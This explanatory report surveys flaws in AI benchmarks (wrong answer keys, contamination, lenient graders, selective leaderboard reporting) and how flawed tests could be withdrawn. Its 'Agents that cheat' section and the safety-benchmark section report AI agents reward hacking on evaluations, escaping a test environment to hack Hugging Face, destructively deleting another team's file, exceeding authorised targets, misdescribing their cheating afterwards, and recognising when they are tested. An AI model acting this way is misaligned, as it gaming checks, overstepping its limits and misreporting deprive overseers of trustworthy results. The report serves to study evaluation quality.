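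*GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, published in the newsletter Transformer in April 2026, described government testing as broken. Transformer also reported that CAISI, the American institute, was about to get a new director. The NSA, which runs the government's classified hacking tests, has many experts of its own, so it depends less on companies' judgment than a civilian institute might. But it still needs companies to give it their models early.

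Anthropic has said it aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and protect their independence. Governments without a plan of their own may well start from Anthropic's. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties saw the same thing happen on Europe's standards committees, where work often began without a draft and companies that already had an internal policy could "set the frame".

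## What flaws have been found in widely used AI benchmarks?

Researchers have found that widely used AI benchmarks contain wrong answers and questions that models had already seen in training, and that their scoring programs sometimes reject good work or accept bad work. One popular leaderboard also let companies test many versions of a model and publish only the best score. Some of these errors were larger than the gaps between leading models' scores. Most of the evidence is about tests of what models can do, rather than tests of whether they behave safely.

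### Wrong answers in MMLU

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. It appeared in 2021, and for several years developers routinely used it to compare language models. Students helped collect the questions from textbooks, exams and quizzes on the internet.

Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 questions from each MMLU subject and estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors. Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57 of its 100 questions, including 33 where the answer key was wrong. In college chemistry, for example, careless copying sometimes turned part of a long question into option A and dropped the original option D.

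This error rate can lower scores and put models in the wrong order. If the answer key for a 1,000-question test were wrong on 65 questions, a model that knew every correct answer would score 93.5%. (MMLU's real ceiling is probably a little higher, since some of its faulty questions are only unclear.) If Model A answered 900 of the other 935 questions correctly and happened to match 5 of the wrong keys, it would score 90.5%. If Model B answered 890 correctly but matched 20 wrong keys, it would score 91% and rank above Model A, despite being the weaker model.

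In professional law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues thought this might be a sign of memorisation. A model can match a wrong answer key if it saw the key in training.

Their evidence on rankings is weaker than their evidence on errors. When they left out the faulty virology questions, one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 rose from 16th place to joint first. But only 43 sound questions remained, and the models in joint first place beat those in joint fifth by one question. The original scores also came from a separate leaderboard, which may have run the models differently. GPT-4's score in human sexuality fell from 91% to 43%. Removing bad questions could cause a fall that large only if about 84 of every 100 questions were bad, so something else must have changed between the two runs.

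### Faulty tests and remembered answers in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified closely resembles the hypothetical benchmark of 200 buggy programs, some of which had faulty checks. Each task gives a model a real bug report from an open-source Python project. The model writes a repair without seeing the tests, and the repaired program must pass all of them. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older version and kept 500.

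OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) also presented the benchmark as part of the company's work on its safety policy, which treated the ability to do software engineering unaided as a key component of "Medium" risk from model autonomy. A test that underestimated this ability could therefore make models look safer than they were.

Eighteen months later OpenAI abandoned the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. The most common fault was a test that required one particular way of writing the repair. One test rejected any repair that lacked a function called "get_annotation", a name the task description never mentioned. Other tests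 checked for things the description had not mentioned, and in one case they covered three bugs when the description covered only one.

About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, were faulty. If a model could not solve any of them fairly, it could score at most about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the leading models had nearly run out of tasks they could solve by skill alone. The true maximum is uncertain, because OpenAI considered some of the 82 extremely difficult rather than impossible, and it did not audit the other 362 tasks.

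Some models passed the faulty tests because their training data contained test questions or answers, a problem called contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Its written reasoning on one of them included the detail that a later version of the software had introduced an option, which the hidden tests required but the task description did not. Contamination is hard to avoid when the tasks come from public projects that AI developers also use for training.

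OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5, question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or their official solutions. Gemini reproduced one solution, including its line numbers, from little more than the task's identification code. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used a further model to check for leaks. OpenAI gave examples rather than a rate, so readers can't tell from the audit how many points each model gained. The finding is still credible, partly because it counts against OpenAI's own model and a benchmark OpenAI had built.

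OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and asked other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, in which it had found fewer and milder cases of contamination.

### Agents that pass by doing nothing

Tests can also accept incorrect work. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, July 2025) cites earlier research on repairs that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests without fixing the bug. Such repairs made 24% of the top 50 positions on the benchmark's leaderboard wrong.

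Zhu and colleagues then checked ten popular benchmarks for AI agents to see whether an agent needs the relevant skill to complete the tasks, and whether the scoring program can tell when an agent has completed them. Seven benchmarks failed the first check and seven failed the second.

The simplest case is τ-bench, which tests customer service agents. In its airline section, 38% of the tasks are intentionally impossible. For example, a customer might ask to change a non-refundable ticket, and a good agent should refuse. The benchmark counts such a task as a success if the booking records are unchanged at the end. An agent that does nothing therefore scores 38%, more than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o.

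| Benchmark | What it tests | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline section) | Customer service | An agent that did nothing passed the impossible tasks | 38% for no work |
| SWE-Lancer | Programming | Agents could replace the tests | Up to 100% for no work |
| KernelBench | Programming for graphics chips | The test inputs varied too little | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Using websites | The scoring accepted padded answers and some blank ones | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
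| OSWorld (browser section) | Using a computer | Websites changed and broke 13 of the 46 tasks | 28 points too low |
| CVE-Bench | Hacking websites | The scoring counted some attacks that had not worked | About 33 points too high |

The figures for τ-bench and SWE-Lancer are the scores that a useless or dishonest agent could get. Published scores were not necessarily too high by that much, since most developers enter agents that try to do the work. The OSWorld figure comes from testing a real agent, and that benchmark got worse even though no one changed it.

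τ-bench is also the benchmark whose wrong answer keys made agents look overconfident in Princeton University's tests. Almost every agent predicted its own success better on the tasks with sound keys.

### Tests of the wrong thing

A benchmark can have correct answers and fair scoring and still measure the wrong thing. Psychologists face the same problem with personality tests, and they use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures what it is said to measure.

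*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is probably the largest review of this problem in AI. It began with a search for new language model benchmarks in 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, most of them published between 2020 and 2024. After a language model did the first round of sorting, 29 experts chose 445 papers and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

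Most of the papers (78%) defined the quality that the benchmark was meant to measure, but almost half of these definitions were contested. The definition of "harmlessness" is contested, for example, so a company and a regulator could agree that a model scores 95% for harmlessness and still disagree about whether it is harmless. Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers said it did, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete tasks from real life.

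Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark built from AIME, a school mathematics competition. Students take it without calculators, so the problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score therefore doesn't predict how it will do with awkward numbers, even if every answer in the key is right.

Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or gave a margin of error when they compared models. A reported margin of error may also be wrong, because some ways of computing benchmark scores produce invalid estimates of uncertainty, as Keller and colleagues point out.

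The review's percentages are fairly imprecise. When two experts reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A benchmark may also be good even if its paper gives no evidence of construct validity, but a company that puts the benchmark into its safety policy can't tell from the paper whether it is.

### Publishing the best of many scores

Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer. A formula turns these votes into a score that accounts for the strength of each model's opponents.

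Arena let companies test unreleased versions of a model in private and then publish the score of only the version they released. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, and that Google tested ten in the first three months of 2025. It found no academic laboratory that had tested models privately.

Picking the highest of several scores inflates the result even if the model versions are identical. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice and got scores of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so a 17-point gap is not unusual. With a margin of that size, a company that discards all but its highest score would on average get a result about 6 points too high from two identical entries, and about 21 points too high from 27.

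Arena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could test as many versions as Arena had room for. It put the gain from such testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that even this would disappear as visitors cast new votes. It also objected that the much larger gains in a simulation by Singh and colleagues depended on how widely they had assumed the versions would vary. This objection is fair, since Singh and colleagues give the simulated gain as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

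Both sides had something to gain. Several of the critics worked for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. Arena was defending its product.

New votes remove the effect of luck, as Arena says, but they don't remove the advantage a company gains by learning from private tests which version Arena's visitors like best. Arena considers such testing a benefit because it helps companies find their best model. But the version visitors like best may not be the best for other purposes, or even the one the public gets. In April 2025, Meta's entry turned out to be a version of Llama 4 that Meta had customised to please human judges. Arena's operators said Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025).

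Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score, including those of versions that companies never release. Arena has not done so, and the policy in its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still lets companies test several versions in private. Arena now marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release. To get a score for a model just before release, a company must also confirm in writing that it will release the same model.

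### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games that a model must work out without being told the rules or the goal. People can solve all of them. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, but Faisal (2026) noted in *ARC Prize 2026* that it did so only with a special test setup. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize, the benchmark's publisher (quoted by Mowshowitz that month).

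The two setups differ in what the model retains between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes them in connection with an earlier model, which scored 62.7% on one and 99.9% on the other. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes and loses the rest of its reasoning after each move. The adapted setup, which uses features OpenAI designed for its own models, keeps the reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets long.

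The amount of reasoning the tester allows also affects scores, but mainly in the standard setup. GPT-6 Astra's score there rose from 17.5% at the "low" setting to 62.7% at the maximum, while its score in the adapted setup rose only from 98% to 98.6%. At the maximum setting, the adapted run cost about a third less than the standard one.

The standard setup compares models from different companies under the same conditions, while the adapted setup measures what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. Neither score is a mistake, but a safety policy should usually rely on the higher one, because people who misuse a model can use those features too.

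A score can mislead when it is quoted without its setup. ARC Prize's policy is to report results from the standard and adapted setups separately and label them, but its website lists only one ARC-AGI-3 score for each model. It lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July 2026, using the standard setup, and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September, using the adapted one. On the standard setup alone, the score rose from about 8% to 63%, which is still remarkable progress for two months.

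OpenAI had already objected to GPT-5.6's low score. According to The Decoder, OpenAI ran the model with its own software and said GPT-5.6 had beaten Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30% on the official test. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the technical setup as well as the model. ARC Prize answered that only a standard setup allows a fair comparison. Both were right, and publishing both scores was a sensible way to settle the matter.

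### Agents that cheat

An agent can also raise its score by exploiting a weakness in the test, which researchers call reward hacking. In an extreme case in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

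Milder cheating is common in cybersecurity tests. The UK AI Security Institute ran five leading models 475 times each and found that all five tried to cheat. The Decoder reported rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Asking the models about it afterwards was not a reliable check, because they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. The institute thought that some of them might have misunderstood the rules.

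Cheating can change scores a great deal. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models the same 23 hacking tasks. They passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Explicit warnings not to cheat cut the rate of cheating from 33% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Each model tried each task only once under each set of instructions, so the averages are more reliable than the results for any single model.

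Earlier audits of Cybench, another hacking benchmark, found much less cheating. Kouremetis cites a NIST audit that found it in 0.3% of logs and another audit that found it in 3.4% of successful runs. In his own study, 37.1% of successful runs involved cheating. The NIST figure isn't directly comparable because it covers all logs, not just successful runs. The audits may also have covered different models, so a low rate in one is not a good reason to skip the next.

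On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the test puts each model through 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. It also counts harmful shortcuts as cheating. For example, one agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

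| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The small differences at the top of this table don't mean much. The rate is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one of them and never in the others would score 4%. The gap between the top four models and the bottom two is far too large for a single scenario to explain.

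### Thinner evidence on safety benchmarks

Much of what researchers know about faults in safety testing comes from tests of dangerous abilities, especially hacking. The clearest case is CVE-Bench, which overstated agents' hacking ability, an error on the cautious side. SWE-bench Verified's faulty tests understated what models could do, which is riskier.

There is less evidence about tests of how models behave, such as whether they refuse harmful requests or tell the truth. Only 8% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, or about 36, concerned alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Zhu and colleagues' ten benchmarks included one on cybersecurity and none on refusals or honesty. Behavioural tests may be just as flawed as the others. If a safety test only checks that no harm occurred, a model can probably pass by failing to understand the task, much as the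 agent passed τ-bench's impossible tasks by doing nothing.

Behavioural tests can also be hard to audit. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, as the NSA does with its hacking tests, so outsiders can't check them as Gema and colleagues checked MMLU. Developers also write some of the tests themselves. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built one to see whether a model given a very hard task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and that the new model never did. The improvement may well be real, but OpenAI also ran the test and announced the result in its own publicity. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test harder to interpret.

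### When each flaw came to light

| Benchmark | Appeared | Flaw made public | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2021 | June 2024 | Researchers released a checked subset but did not correct the original |
| Chatbot Arena | 2023 | April 2025 | Arena changed how it labels scores but still allows private tests |
| τ-bench | 2024 | July 2025 | By March 2026 researchers were using a subset without the known grading errors |
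| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | By July 2025 (bad repairs accepted); February 2026 (good repairs rejected, contamination) | OpenAI dropped it in February 2026 |
| CVE-Bench | 2025 | July 2025 | Zhu and colleagues corrected it as part of their audit |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | September 2026 (effect of the setup) | ARC Prize began reporting both setups |
| Cybench | 2024 | By July 2026 (cheating) | Anthropic had already described it as saturated, meaning too easy to separate the best models |

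The quickest corrections came from people who controlled the benchmark or were already working on it. MMLU went about three years without a systematic audit of its errors, although its questions were public. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified when it published its own audit, at least seven months after other researchers had shown that the tests accepted incorrect fixes. That decision applied only to OpenAI, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page still lists the benchmark, now labeled "Flawed".

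## Why do flawed AI benchmarks stay in use, and what would remove them sooner?

Evaluators keep using flawed AI benchmarks because they already have the software to run them and because they can't compare scores on a new test with last year's. Usually no one has the job of withdrawing a bad test. Some maintainers now number their versions and publish corrections, but this only helps people who check for them. Expiry dates and fixed rules for withdrawal are still only proposals. Few AI benchmarks have a named person or body that must answer reports of errors in public and decide what to do about them, though having one would probably get bad tests withdrawn soonest.

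| Why a flawed test stays | Proposed remedy | Tried for AI by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Toolkits and company reports repeat it | Version numbers and published errata | Yes, but uncorrected copies stay in use |
| Everyone depends on one test | More than one accepted test | Only in draft guidance |
| New scores don't match old ones | Running both versions for a time | In individual studies, not as a rule |
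| A law refers to it | Expiry dates and triggers for withdrawal | No |
| Critics have to prove the fault | Open comments with public answers | On some benchmarks' own websites, but not for NIST's AI drafts |
| The questions are secret | Sample questions and outside reviewers | Rarely |

### The tests that come with the toolkit

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) reviewed 61 reports that major developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, published about their models between January 2022 and November 2025. The reports used 190 benchmarks in total. The paper then studied 60 text-based benchmarks in detail, some from the reports and some from elsewhere. By its measure, 29 of the 60 were saturated, meaning they could no longer reliably separate the best models. The oldest of the 60 had been out for nine and a half years.

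People probably still report saturated benchmarks partly out of habit, since the scores can't help a buyer choose between the leading models. A saturated benchmark isn't necessarily bad, because all of those models may have mastered the task.

Official advice also favours familiar tests. *Best Practice*, the guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science that government AI institutes completed in July 2026, recommends that outside evaluators start by surveying public benchmarks. It mentions that two testing toolkits, Inspect and Moonshot, include many of them, and it suggests considering whether others have reported results on the same benchmark. This is sensible for an evaluator with little money, since earlier results help show whether a new one is plausible, but it also gives an advantage to whichever test came first. The guide does ask evaluators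 to watch for saturation and, where possible, to look at the questions, which would expose many bad answer keys.

Checking a benchmark's questions takes time and often expertise. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes running Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests for the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect toolkit. The maintainers found that judging whether a test was any good took a lot of effort, and that poor documentation made published results hard to reproduce. An evaluator could easily assume that someone has thoroughly checked every test in a government-backed toolkit, much as programmers assumed that NIST had checked every generator in SP 800-90.

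### Corrections that don't replace the original

When researchers fix a benchmark, the faulty version remains in circulation. For example, Gema and colleagues released a corrected subset of MMLU. EvalScope's *MMLU-Redux* page shows that this toolkit offers the subset as a separately named benchmark, so evaluators get the corrections only if they know to select it.

Even the uncorrected MMLU has existed in several forms. In *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, compared different toolkits' versions. They produced widely different scores and even changed the order of the models.

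Mathematical benchmarks have the same problem, including those written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The checker confirms only that a proof establishes the statement as someone coded it. If that person left out a condition, the statement may be impossible to prove, or much easier than the original problem. People still tend to trust these benchmarks because the checker rejects invalid proofs.

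*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audits five Lean benchmarks and their copies. One of them, miniF2F, has 488 problems and at least five widely used versions, and papers often don't specify which version they used. Automatic checks of six roughly full-size versions found between 0 and 13 provable faults in each. Thirteen impossible problems would lower even a perfect model's score by almost three percentage points.

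### Version numbers and errata

Inspect Evals now requires each of its more than 200 tests to carry a version such as 3-A, according to its *Task Versioning*. Maintainers raise the number when a change could affect scores and the letter when it affects how users run the test. They must also add each new version to a public changelog.

A new version number doesn't show which of a benchmark's old answers were wrong. BIRD, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries, got an updated set of tasks in November 2025. *SALUS* (2026) compared it with an earlier version and found 475 tasks whose official answer had changed. It then excluded tasks where the question had changed too, or where the old and new queries gave the same result. A manual check confirmed that the old answer was wrong in all 109 remaining tasks.

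Two corrected benchmarks from August 2026 set a better example by recording their changes. *SciCode-Verified* (2026) revises a test of scientific programming and records the old text, the new text and the reason for every change. A fix was accepted only after an independent review had reproduced the fault and tried to refute the correction. An automatic check then confirmed that the released files contained every recorded change and no others. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), which revises a test about long documents, publishes the original file beside the corrected one so that anyone can compare them. Its record is less complete, because 13 entries give a change but no reasoning.

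Errata don't reach people who already have a copy. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) found this problem with European laws, internet standards and retracted scientific papers. The faulty original usually stays online, and the training datasets the paper examined lacked the correction notices. The paper suggests labeling each faulty document with a pointer to its correction, so that dataset builders can drop or replace the text. Benchmark files could carry similar labels.

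So far, though, maintainers have shown little interest in labelling old tests. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a public database of 101,955 results on 635 benchmarks. It has a field for marking a model or benchmark as deprecated or superseded, but nobody had filled it in for any benchmark. This may change, since the field is new and voluntary, but only if someone is willing to mark a test as obsolete.

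Accepting more than one test would also reduce reliance on a default. NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon framework goes further by helping organisations build their own tests (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026). One faulty answer key then can't mislead everybody, but buyers can no longer compare products. Having alternatives isn't enough either, since RSA made Dual_EC_DRBG its default even though SP 800-90 also contained three sound generators.

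### Comparing new scores with old ones

San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deprecating Benchmarks* that AI laboratories gain little by retiring an old benchmark that makes their models look good, and that its creators want to protect their reputations. Retiring a benchmark also disrupts leaderboards and undermines companies' past public claims.

There is also an honest reason to keep a flawed benchmark: after a correction, new scores can't be compared fairly with old ones unless the older models are retested. In the hypothetical benchmark of 200 buggy programs, faulty checks rejected 20 correct repairs, so a model scored 52% instead of 62%. Suppose last year's model scored 44% on the same faulty version, where the checks rejected five of its correct repairs. Its true score was 46.5%. If the company corrects the benchmark and tests only the new model, it will report an 18-point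 gain, from 44% to 62%. The real gain is 15.5 points, and the faulty version showed a gain of only 8.

Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* gives two ways to avoid this mistake: run the old model on the new version, or run the new model on the old version. Its example is MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering. In February 2026 the maintainers raised the time limit to six minutes per task, so a newer model might do better because it has longer to work. Both solutions cost money, especially for AI agents, whose tasks can take many steps.

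A conversion, such as adding five points to every old score, can't account for corrections to a benchmark, because they affect models differently and can move scores in either direction. After Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 Lean problems that had been impossible to prove, one model solved three of them and another solved two. But when they tested models on a corrected version of ProofNet, another Lean benchmark, scores fell because the old version had made some problems too easy. In *SciCode-Verified*, all four models with matching runs went from failing to passing on four problems whose stored answers had become unreachable.

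Evaluators therefore need an overlap period when they run the same models on the old and new versions of a benchmark. Researchers who correct a benchmark often do this for a few models, but it isn't a general rule. Evaluators can also easily start too late, because once a company stops offering an old model, outsiders can't run it on the new version unless they have downloaded a copy.

An overlap would also give people time to find faults in the replacement. San Joaquin and colleagues wrote a fictional sample withdrawal notice for the original SWE-bench, which gave users from May to November 2025 to move to a better test, SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, three months after the fictional deadline.

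### When the law refers to a test

Suppose that a European harmonised standard names an accuracy test for software that ranks job applicants, and a researcher finds that a tenth of its official answers are wrong. Larkfield, the hypothetical firm that sells such software, has used the test to show that it complies with the AI Act. Under Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012, the researcher's discovery would have to go through these steps:

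1. The researcher persuades a member state or the European Parliament to object.
2. The objector sends the European Commission a detailed explanation of why the standard falls short of the law.
3. The Commission consults a committee of national representatives or other experts.
4. If the Commission wants to restrict or withdraw the standard's citation, it submits a draft decision to a committee of national representatives, which can block it by a qualified majority.
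5. The Commission tells the standards organisation what it has decided and can ask for a revision.

Larkfield keeps its presumption of conformity throughout, and Article 11 sets no deadline for the decision. The rules are also slightly harder on objections made after the Commission has cited the standard. For earlier objections, the committee in step 4 can only give advice.

The standards organisations can revise a standard without a formal objection, and they review each one at least every five years. A five-year cycle is slow for AI, given that SWE-bench Verified lasted 18 months. A revised standard also needs a new citation before it has legal effect. The Commission often accepts both the old and new versions during a transition period, an overlap that AI benchmarks lack. But a long transition would be a mistake if the old test were passing unsafe products.

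The EU's threshold for general-purpose models, 10<sup>25</sup> training operations, is easier to change. Under Articles 51 and 97 of the AI Act, the Commission can change it through a delegated act after consulting national experts. The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object and can extend this by another three. If neither objects, the new figure takes effect. The process therefore takes months rather than the years a new law would take.

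The Act requires the Commission to update the figure "when necessary", but Article 51 sets no date for checking whether an update is needed, so the figure can stay in force indefinitely. By contrast, the Commission's power to change it runs for five years from August 2024, then renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes this.

Developers can challenge how the EU AI Act's threshold applies to their own models, but outside researchers who think the threshold is too high have no equivalent right. However, a panel of independent scientists set up under the Act can alert the EU's AI Office to a model they think should be covered.

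San Joaquin and colleagues want the AI Office to publish lists of benchmarks that companies should stop using to test for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons. Companies would then have to update their published results by a deadline. They base this on Articles 15 and 51 of the EU AI Act, which seems optimistic because Article 15 only tells the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, and Article 51 would require a delegated act. The AI Office could still publish the lists as advice. NIST's bulletin against Dual_EC_DRBG in September 2013 was only advice, and RSA passed it on to customers within two weeks.

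### Triggers and expiry dates

San Joaquin and colleagues list seven grounds for withdrawing a benchmark:

- saturation
- contamination
- unbalanced data
- many wrong answers
- a task that no longer matters
- assumptions that no longer hold
- words or labels whose meaning has changed

They deliberately set no numerical limits and compare their list to case law, which develops as people decide particular cases. This makes the list flexible, but a company that wants to keep a flattering benchmark can always argue that the benchmark's faults aren't serious enough to justify removing it.

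A numerical trigger would be harder to evade. Akhtar and colleagues want benchmark makers to decide in advance when they will revise or retire a test, and their measure of saturation could help. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the statistical uncertainty in that gap. If the result is R, the saturation index is e<sup>−R²</sup>. An index near 1 means the gap is small compared with the uncertainty.

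Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, the best model scores 81% and the fifth best scores 78%. By the usual formula, the uncertainty in the gap is about 2.6 points. The saturation index would then be 0.25, which Akhtar and colleagues class as low. But they treat a benchmark of 500 tasks as if it had only about 22, the square root of 500, because the usual formula would make very large benchmarks look far more precise than the rest. This raises the uncertainty to 12 points and the index to 0.94, which they class as very high.

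A rule that withdrew benchmarks above 0.9 would therefore keep or discard this one depending on a technical choice. Akhtar and colleagues tested the effect of this choice and found that the ranking of the 60 benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% of them stayed in the same category. The count of 29 saturated benchmarks also depends on this choice. The index is good for deciding which benchmarks to review first, but it is too sensitive to this choice to be used to withdraw them automatically.

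Saturation is also the wrong reason to withdraw many safety tests. If every leading model scores 95% on a test of hacking ability, the test no longer ranks them, but it still shows that they all need safeguards. A high rate of errors in the test itself is a better reason. Both MMLU and SWE-bench Verified would have exceeded a limit of 5%, for example, although such a limit works only if someone measures the error rate.

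An expiry date can end a benchmark's use even if nobody notices a fault. Among AI benchmarks, *WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025), a test of mathematics for wireless communications, comes closest to having one. Its makers have committed to post errata and release at least one new version a year for three years from October 2025. That is a minimum period of maintenance, and nobody is required to stop using the test when it ends. A cautious evaluator could still treat October 2028 as an expiry date unless the makers renew the commitment.

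Expiry dates carry more risk in law. If the EU's threshold lapsed, the developers it covers would escape their duties whenever officials were late with a replacement, and some would have reason to cause the delay. A safer rule would give the Commission a deadline for publishing a decision to keep, change or drop the threshold, and would keep the old one in force until the decision was published. NIST reviews its cryptography publications every five years in roughly this way, although the reviews run late.

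### Who has to prove that a test is wrong?

In 2007 NIST left critics of Dual_EC_DRBG to prove that someone held the secret number, which they couldn't do. Critics of a public benchmark have an easier task, because anyone can look at a question and check the answer. But when the evidence is unclear, the existing answer usually stands. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* documents about 95 questions on which a capable AI system disagreed with the answer key but the key couldn't be proved wrong, and it leaves those answers unchanged.

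That is reasonable for editing the answer key, since replacing one doubtful answer with another wouldn't improve it, but less so for scoring. A benchmark's makers could leave disputed questions out of the main score until someone settles them.

The reviewers also checked only questions that one system had answered confidently but, according to the key, incorrectly. This method is efficient at finding errors that lower that system's score, but it misses questions where the system and the key give the same wrong answer. The makers acknowledge that the overall error rate is still unknown.

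Critics often lack the information they need to reproduce a score. In Reuel and colleagues' database, 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method lacked at least one basic setting, such as the maximum length of the model's answer. For tests of AI agents, none of the entries described the plan or the limits of the evaluation. On the 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 17% on average. Some developers may have published these details in documents that the database didn't capture.

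Organisations also rarely repeat each other's tests. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. When several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of these differences may come from the test setup and others from errors, but nobody can tell which without knowing the settings.

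A critic with evidence of a flaw still needs someone to send it to. Inspect Evals handles this well because its changelogs link each new version to the proposed code changes behind it, so outsiders can follow what the maintainers did. NIST's 2016 rule about publishing and answering comments doesn't cover its AI guidance, and NIST says only that it "may release" the comments on TEVV-Athlon. NIST could extend the rule to its AI guidance without a new law.

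Some benchmarks no longer have anyone to respond when flaws are reported. San Joaquin and colleagues imagine a university group that has run out of money to maintain a test of dangerous chemistry. A government safety institute waits a set time for a reply, then adds the test to its list of withdrawn benchmarks. Under their proposal, a benchmark's makers could appeal to a board of independent experts. This is a sensible protection, because a company might try to get a test withdrawn just because its model did badly. No government has set up such a system, so it's unclear how well it would resist a determined company.

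### AITE and hidden questions

NIST launched AITE (Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation) in July 2026 to test models on data their developers have not seen. An outside organisation supplies an original dataset and a task, developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores (NIST road map, 2026). According to NIST's *FAQs*, the agency protects the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, which officials may not freely release.

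This is a good defence against contamination, because developers can't train a model on questions they don't have. AITE also closes the loophole that let companies test many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best score. NIST's *AITE Overview* says the agency posts the results of every submitted system and names the organisation that submitted it. Companies that expect a poor result can still choose not to submit a system.

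Hiding the questions may not make a benchmark last much longer. Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, though they studied only four private ones. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) was more favourable, concluding that all the short-lived benchmarks it rated would last substantially longer with more confidentiality. But it based this on ratings of the benchmarks' practices, which it says can't be tested against experience without more long-lived benchmarks. The two findings are compatible, because models that can't memorise a benchmark's answers can still saturate it by getting better at the task.

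AITE's first results already show the drawback of secrecy. One of its three tests shows a model an image of a small region of the human genome and a description of the genetic variants in it. The model must say whether all the variants are correct. NIST ran 10,000 trials on a model that its *AITE Test Results* identifies only as "Example Model 1". The average error rate was 56%, plus or minus about one percentage point.

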